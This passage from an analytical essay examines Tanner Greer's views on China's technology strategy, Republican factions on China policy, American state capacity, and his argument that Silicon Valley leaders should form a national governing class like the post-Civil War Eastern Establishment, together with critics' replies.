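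Greer could reply that a lag of some months is small, and that by his own rule what matters is whether it is shrinking, which a single measurement can't show. He could also say that China's lead in natural language research is too new to have produced much, since in batteries its research lead came more than a decade before its current dominance. That may be true, but then nobody can test his claim about AI for years.

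AI might also make Greer's figures on graduates less important. One reader of the speech suggested that a model may soon be better than any scientist or team of scientists, which would make specialised training "a depreciating asset". If so, a country with better models but fewer researchers could stay ahead.

### What Greer says about AI

Greer has written less about AI than one might expect, and in 2024 he had "some doubts" about its economic importance. In *Xi Jinping's Plan to Save China Through Science* he admits that the ending of the Foreign Policy essay is "a bit weaselly" because he was unsure how much AI would matter. He thinks the digital revolution changed life far less than people suppose. He believes an industrial revolution changes the physical basis of society, as when steel replaced wood, so AI could cause one only by enabling advances in more basic industries such as energy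 or materials science. His example is a skyscraper built with synthetic spider silk instead of steel.

By this standard, AI could transform software and office work without producing the revolution that China is betting on. But Greer and Yu wrote that if forecasts of explosive growth from AI were even "remotely accurate", technology might give China the new source of growth it needs.

Greer warns against treating China's technology plan as only an AI plan. Xi began talking about a new technological revolution years before ChatGPT, and Chinese leaders place AI on a long list with quantum computing, plant breeding, green energy and aerospace. In Greer's reading, Xi gave none of these priority over the rest. If he is right, an American policy aimed only at staying ahead in AI would leave most of the contest to China.

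### Can Washington hold to one strategy?

At the end of the 2026 speech, Greer asks what it would take for America to come back in this "race". He does not answer the question or propose a technology policy, but he had already studied the people who would have to carry one out.

Between August and December 2024, Greer interviewed more than thirty Republicans, from congressional staff to cabinet-level officials, about China policy. The Foreign Policy Research Institute published a preview, *The Battle to Shape Trump's China Policy* (2024), just before the election and the full survey, *Obscurity By Design* (2025), the following March. His blog summary, *The Eight Tribes of Trump and China* (2025), is named after the eight schools of thought he identified, four on geopolitics and four on economics.

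Greer found that Republicans in the geopolitical debate differed less over China than over "American power and state capacity". Pessimists described a slow executive branch, a rancorous Congress and a public with no interest in foreign affairs. They concluded that America must limit its ambitions, either by concentrating on China or by retreating from conflict with it. Optimists saw many of the same problems but considered them bad choices that Trump could reverse.

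The economic schools disagree about both the aim and the means:

| School | What America should win | Preferred means |
|---|---|---|
| Techno-nationalists | Leadership in selected new technologies | Defence contracts, research funding, export controls |
| Dynamists | Leadership in new technologies | Deregulation and a smaller, freer civil service |
| Industrialists | A broad revival of manufacturing | Subsidies, tariffs and planning |
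| Trade Warriors | A broad revival of manufacturing | Tariffs, which need few officials |

"Techno-nationalist" has a narrower meaning here than in Greer's other writing, because the Dynamists also want technology to make the nation strong. The two schools disagree about whether federal officials can help. Greer lists the stakes of the AI race and chip export controls among the disputes that do not split neatly between the schools, and he thinks one ambitious official could have an unusually large influence on these issues.

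Trump hired people from all eight schools and likes his staff to disagree. Greer thinks this makes the administration unlikely to talk itself into another Iraq War, but says it sacrifices "conceptual coherence and policy consistency". Officials may support the same tariff for incompatible reasons, to protect an industry or to gain leverage in a negotiation, and then quarrel when it can't do both. Turnover is also high. In his first term, Trump had four national security advisers and six secretaries or acting secretaries of defence.

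None of Greer's interviewees brought up how Beijing might respond to American policy until he asked. All of them could then discuss it, and some did so thoughtfully.

The surveys are good evidence of disagreement within one party around an election. They can't show what the administration later did, and people who disagree about goals may still stick to the same policies. Nearly all the Republicans Greer studied, for example, accepted some mix of tariffs, export controls and industrial policy. The difficulty of keeping to a long-term strategy also predates Trump's second term. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study of the Biden administration's China policy concluded that the largest challenge was sustaining such a strategy across administrations, budget cycles and election years.

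A government that settles on a strategy also needs officials to carry it out. In *State Capacity and American Power* (2026), another Carnegie study, the Vanderbilt political scientist David Lewis argues that federal cuts since 2025 have compounded a long decline. The cuts removed 20 per cent of the State Department's staff and 95 per cent of the staff at USAID, the foreign aid agency. Many embassies have no confirmed ambassador, and decisions wait for overworked senior officials because nobody below them can sign off. Like Lindsey, Lewis also blames the government's long reliance on contractors, which he says left its offices full of administrators instead of "makers or doers".

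Greer and Lewis make similar complaints about management, but Lewis wants the government to hire more people and do more of its work directly. Lewis's study concerns foreign policy, so it is only indirect evidence about technology. He notes that capacity at the Defense Department, which matters more to the Techno-nationalists, grew in the years up to 2024.

Cuts to research funding affect the contest with China more directly. The Strategist blames successive American administrations for spending too little on research and the current one for substantial cuts. It also cites a projection that China will overtake the United States in public research spending by 2028. The damage will be slow to appear in university rankings. Alex Usher, a higher-education consultant, told the Times that papers in the leading journals are based on research begun four or five years earlier.

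Rebuilding would be slow too. Lewis estimates that many of the benefits of hiring and training new officials now might not fully arrive for ten to fifteen years. The Techno-nationalists in Greer's survey fear that America may have only a few years to prepare for a conflict. Greer suggested in 2024, based on his reading of the Chinese plan, that there might be more time. He argued that China could not achieve technological dominance by 2027 and that its plan would work best if the following years were peaceful.

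## Who does he think could rebuild American capacity?

In 2020 Greer thought Silicon Valley could rebuild American capacity. At the end of *On Cultures That Build*, he wrote that the technology industry had kept a building culture alive while the rest of the country lost its own. He thought America might recover if cultural authority moved from Washington and New York to places like Silicon Valley. The industry would need its own media and political institutions, free of East Coast patronage networks. He urged rich technologists to begin with political and social experiments close to home, in San Francisco, other Californian towns or perhaps the whole state.

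The founders Greer admired had been outcasts, but San Francisco was filling with young people who had followed the approved path through upper-class American life, and he was already worried about whether the building spirit would survive their arrival. By his own theory it might not, because these people learned as children to petition the authorities. The industry will attract more of them as it becomes more prestigious.

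By 2025 he was asking, more ambitiously, for the industry's leaders to become a national governing class. He makes the case in *The Making of a Techno-Nationalist Elite*, a long review in American Affairs of *The Technological Republic* (2025). Alexander Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, wrote the book with Nicholas Zamiska, one of his employees.

### What Karp and Zamiska ask for

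Karp and Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers owe their fortunes to the American nation and should be loyal to it. They want technology firms to provide public goods, as they say Palantir does, and to help define a national project. They complain that brilliant people instead make "lifestyle technologies" that let the highly educated feel richer than they are.

Greer mostly agrees with Karp and Zamiska, but he objects that they hold up the patriotic engineers of the past as models without asking what made them patriotic. Their one concrete proposal for binding talented people to the nation is a core curriculum of Western classics at the top universities. Greer counters with the example of John Calhoun, the South Carolina statesman who defended slavery and the rights of the states even though he had read plenty of Plato and Homer.

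He also complains that they call for a return to national values without saying which ones. They take no side even on H-1B visas, which let American firms hire skilled foreigners. In *Book Notes*, a companion post on The Scholar's Stage from December 2025, he says he often wanted to shake Karp by the jacket and yell "Tell me something you actually believe!"

Some of the same criticism applies to Greer. He doesn't take a side on H-1B visas in the review either, and he says little about what a new elite should believe beyond a commitment to national greatness. But he does try to explain how an earlier elite came to share beliefs.

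### How the Eastern Establishment formed

A techno-nationalist, in Greer's sense, thinks technology and national power strengthen each other. A strong state creates a large market where new industries grow, and their wealth makes the state stronger. Alexander Hamilton set out this programme in the 1790s, but Greer says that for decades nobody with enough power wanted to carry it out. Members of leading families saw themselves as leaders of their own states and seldom married outside them. In 1860, no more than half a dozen railways crossed a state border.

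Many of the richest Northerners also depended on slavery. New York merchants financed the cotton trade, and New England's mills spun the cotton. Their political allies in the South opposed central banking, tariffs and federal spending on transport. Greer likens these antebellum elites to Silicon Valley's elites as Karp describes them, since they too distrusted nationalism, lived apart from the public and invested wherever the returns were highest.

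The Civil War ruined the planters and removed their representatives from Congress, which let Republicans pass high tariffs and grant land to transcontinental railways. War orders enriched manufacturers, and the bonds the government sold to pay its armies enriched a new set of bankers. Five of New York's ten largest banks in 1870 had not existed before the war. Between a third and a half of each Harvard class from 1855 to 1861 went to fight. One young officer among them, Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later recalled learning from the war that "Boston is just one city in America."

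In Greer's account, the politicians, officers, industrialists and financiers came out of the war as friends with a common purpose, and their families then intermarried. By the time Theodore Roosevelt was president, it was hard to tell the groups apart. Roosevelt's vice president, his first interior secretary and two of his navy secretaries had all been railway men.

In *The Elite That Built America*, the commentator Aaron Renn praises Greer's essay highly but notes that it covers some of the same ground as the sociologist Digby Baltzell and the business historian Alfred Chandler. Greer explains in *Book Notes* that his own contribution is to argue that the elite's culture, fortunes and political party can't be understood separately.

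### How it kept power

No existing kind of firm could coordinate hundreds of trains across several states, so railway managers invented the modern corporation, with its layers of salaried staff. Competition then drove prices so low that financiers such as J. P. Morgan pushed firms to combine. Between 1897 and 1904, 4,277 industrial firms merged into 257.

Lawyers and judges made this possible. Before the war, a state legislature generally had to charter each corporation individually, for a stated purpose, and most corporations could trade only within their state. Northeastern states replaced individual charters with a standard filing procedure and let companies own shares in one another. In *Wabash v. Illinois* (1886), the Supreme Court barred states from regulating interstate commerce. Earlier courts had broken up insolvent railways, but federal judges began leaving their managers in charge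 and making creditors wait. The sixty-eight companies that reorganised in this way between 1885 and 1900 cut their fixed charges by an average of 34 per cent.

All of this required votes, which came from a Republican coalition of industrialists, the clergy and small businessmen of the Northeast, and prosperous Midwestern farmers, many of them Union veterans. Tariffs protected wool as well as steel, and the revenue paid for veterans' pensions. Greer says that during one budget shortfall Morgan personally lent the army $2.5 million so that the pensions would continue. Greer thinks today's magnates have largely forgotten that a governing coalition has to commit to technological development and that somebody has to persuade its members.

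The founders also worried about sons who could not remember the war. New boarding schools such as Groton (1884) and Hotchkiss (1892) took boys from wealthy families across the country and tried to teach them patriotism, self-discipline and physical courage. Harvard began holding its entrance exam outside Boston, and by 1880 applicants were taking it as far away as California.

Greer concludes that any governing class needs a political coalition, an economic base that gives its members common interests, and its own institutions and customs. The coalition and wealth give it power, and the common interests and customs let it act as a class.

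Greer presents this as a general rule but derives it from a single elite. The Southern planters arguably also met all three conditions before 1861, at least within their own region. They dominated the Democratic Party, shared an interest in slavery and had their own culture, but they used their power to obstruct industry. The conditions may explain how a class comes to govern, but Greer relies on the Civil War to explain why it would want to build anything.

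### What Silicon Valley has and lacks

Greer thinks today's technologists, who have the money to rebuild American capacity, also have the intelligence to do it. In *35 Theses on the WASPs* (January 2026), he tells them that they "live below" their privileges and are "not properly ambitious". He means that they plan products and companies when they should plan changes in law and culture that will outlast them.

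The "tech right" doesn't have a dependable coalition. It helped Donald Trump win his second term, but The Scholar's Stage describes its relations with other Republicans as tense. In *What Silicon Valley can learn from the Eastern Establishment*, Geoff Kabaservice (2026) quotes Greer as saying on a podcast that some technologists have "a tactical alliance with Trump world". Greer said very few of them think about which parts of the country they must look after if they want a friendly government to send electricity to their data centres.

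They also lack the culture. Greer describes the industry as progressive and full of immigrants, and says Karp and Zamiska never explain how it would come to identify with the nation. He also thinks its members show too little interest in raising a next generation, and points out that Karp has no children. He doesn't see how the project could succeed in less than several generations. That is a long time for anyone who hopes a new elite will help in the contest with China, which some of the Republicans Greer interviewed measured in years.

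The theses also suggest where such an elite should begin. Greer says the old Establishment lost its political power in the 1930s, when the Depression discredited the Republicans and the New Deal moved money and influence to the South and West. Texas oil and Hollywood then created fortunes the Establishment did not control, and Ivy League universities changed their admissions only after much of this had happened. Some conservatives, such as the writer Helen Andrews, instead think the Establishment collapsed because those universities stopped favouring its children. If Greer is right, technologists should worry about voters before schools, though he doesn't rank the tasks himself.

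Frank Hecker makes the most detailed attempt to fill the gaps in *The technologists who would rule*. Hecker, who has worked for Silicon Valley companies for most of his career, accepts Greer's three conditions and looks for ways to meet them. He considers money the least of the problems. For schools, he suggests Alpha School, a growing private chain where pupils learn academic subjects from software in the morning and do projects in the afternoon. He also suggests Stanford as the new Harvard.

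Hecker finds the coalition much harder to build, because he thinks opponents of technological progress dominate both parties. He imagines a "Prosperity Party" that would endorse sympathetic Democrats and Republicans and appear beside their names on the ballot. But he admits that every state except New York and Connecticut has in effect outlawed such joint nominations.

Hecker also points out that Greer leaves out the Episcopal Church, the American offshoot of the Church of England. Its services brought rich families together every week, its clergy reminded them of their duty to the poor, and its priests often ran the boarding schools. Hecker can't name a modern equivalent.

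His main doubt concerns the Civil War. He thinks the same industrialists might have stayed divided and made separate deals with the slave states if the North had lost or had let the South leave. He suspects that a new elite may also need to defeat a threat to the nation's existence, and he expects technology leaders to remain split without one. Even victory in a great war may not be enough. When a reader asked why the Second World War had not produced another Establishment, Greer answered that in a way it had, but that the new elite was more fractured and had less of a common culture.

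### Did one elite really govern?

Another reader objected that no single elite could have governed America between 1870 and 1930. States wrote their own company and railway laws and prosecuted trusts. Many cities fought to own their utilities, banking was fragmented, and farmers and workers repeatedly rebelled. The railways fought constant price wars. The reader thought a class that truly governed would have stopped all this.

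Greer replied that he had deliberately written "governing class" and not "ruling class". He meant that the Establishment was perhaps the strongest voice in the coalition that won most often, and he conceded that for most of the period it could not keep control of New York City. But it usually won on the questions it cared about most. The farmers' revolts failed, the gold standard survived, tariffs stayed high and the courts defeated the states that resisted. The reader answered that these were national questions and most governing still happened in states and towns.

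Greer's narrower claim is convincing, and it is enough to support his advice about coalitions. But it is much weaker than his claim in the American Affairs essay, where he writes of the Establishment's "seventy-year dominance of American business and government".

Kabaservice, writing for the Niskanen Center, adds that much of the resistance came from inside the Republican Party. Roosevelt and his successor, William Howard Taft, supported reforms to restrain big business, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil. Men with the same background and friends could still disagree about the trusts. Greer lists Philander Knox, once Andrew Carnegie's lawyer, among the industrial lawyers in Roosevelt's cabinet, but as attorney general Knox sued to break up Morgan's large railway combination in 1902.

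Kabaservice also doubts that industrialists followed any common plan. He cites Corning Glass Works, whose president in the Gilded Age refused to hire a chemist or automate light bulb production. His sons had to recruit scientists without his knowledge. But one example doesn't refute a theory about a class, and the next generation of the family fits Greer's account rather well. The president's son Alanson Houghton went to boarding school and Harvard, ran the company, and became a congressman and an ambassador.

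### Which establishment to copy

Kabaservice would rather have Silicon Valley imitate the elite of 1940 to 1970, which he calls the "second establishment". Output per person grew much faster in those years than between 1870 and 1940, and the country became more equal. That elite's model public servant was Henry Stimson, who ran the War Department for Taft and again for Franklin Roosevelt. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, a committee of business leaders pressed for better schools and a more efficient government. Congress soon raised federal education spending to several times its level at the start of the decade, and funding for scientific research grew tenfold over the next ten years.

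Kabaservice concludes from this that technology leaders should stay above party politics. He expects that if they ally with Trump's Republicans, Democrats will punish them after regaining power. He also doubts the administration is a suitable partner, since it has cut university research and done little to rebuild state capacity.

This contradicts Greer, who thinks a governing class must owe allegiance to a coalition. Greer's theses predate Kabaservice's argument but contain a possible answer to it. Greer says that by the late 1950s, Establishment figures did best in places that voters could not easily reach, such as the courts, the intelligence agencies and the old foundations. They had few defenders when Barry Goldwater's supporters pushed them out of the Republican Party in 1964 and the Vietnam War discredited them. An elite that serves both parties may be good for the country but easy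 to remove. Neither writer shows how much of the growth in his preferred period the elite caused.

Kabaservice's more serious objection to Greer is that technology companies rely on small numbers of highly educated professionals, and AI may eliminate millions of office jobs. In 1925 Henry Ford's company alone employed about three in every 2,000 Americans, at what was then a good wage. Greer himself says the Establishment could not have lasted if industry had not made most Americans better off, though Southerners and rural Westerners saw little of the benefit. Leaders who can't offer jobs will need to offer something else. The closest thing in this debate to a modern veterans' pension may be a proposal Kabaservice cites from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who wants billionaires to support higher progressive taxes before an angry public designs worse ones.

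### A national elite and local self-government

Greer's admiration for the Establishment is hard to reconcile with his admiration for the self-governing communities of his earlier essays. The railway corporation was an example of what he calls management, and he dates management's takeover largely to the years when the Establishment was at its height. In 2023 he wrote that the tools Americans had built "destroyed the conditions" that made them so good at creating institutions, yet in 2025 he held up the men who built many of those tools as an example to Silicon Valley.

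He uses the Sanitary Commission in both arguments. In 2023 he credited it to undistinguished women, a description that fits the local chapters better. In the American Affairs essay he describes it as a society led by upper-class Northeasterners, which fits the national leadership. Its first secretary, Frederick Law Olmsted, also founded a club in New York to gather a "true American aristocracy".

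That suggests the two ideals might fit together if a national elite led a federation whose local members ran their own affairs, as in the old associations. The Establishment sometimes worked through local groups. Before the election of 1888, the iron and steel industry's association founded "question clubs" in American towns to debate the tariff. But those clubs existed to win support for a policy the industry had already chosen, and the industrial economy they helped protect turned independent farmers and tradesmen into employees.

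Greer told one reader that he had "tremendous sympathy" for the people who resisted the death of the old republic, and that siding with "the men who did the killing" was a weakness of his two essays. He said he could see both sides, but he has not explained how a new elite could avoid doing the same thing.

In an older Scholar's Stage post, *The Problem Isn’t the ‘Merit,’ It’s the ‘Ocracy’*, Greer endorses a complaint by the philosopher Liam Bright that makes the problem sharper. Bright says that when people attack liberal technocrats as a governing class, the technocrats point to their competence but never give a reason to think their interests match the majority's. Silicon Valley's reputation for getting things done is also a claim to competence. Greer's best reply is that an elite that depends on votes must give voters something in return. But a voter who gets a pension or a tariff in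 exchange for support is still relying on someone else to run things. The local experiments Greer proposed in 2020 would have given ordinary people more practice in governing themselves, but he doesn't return to them in the review.
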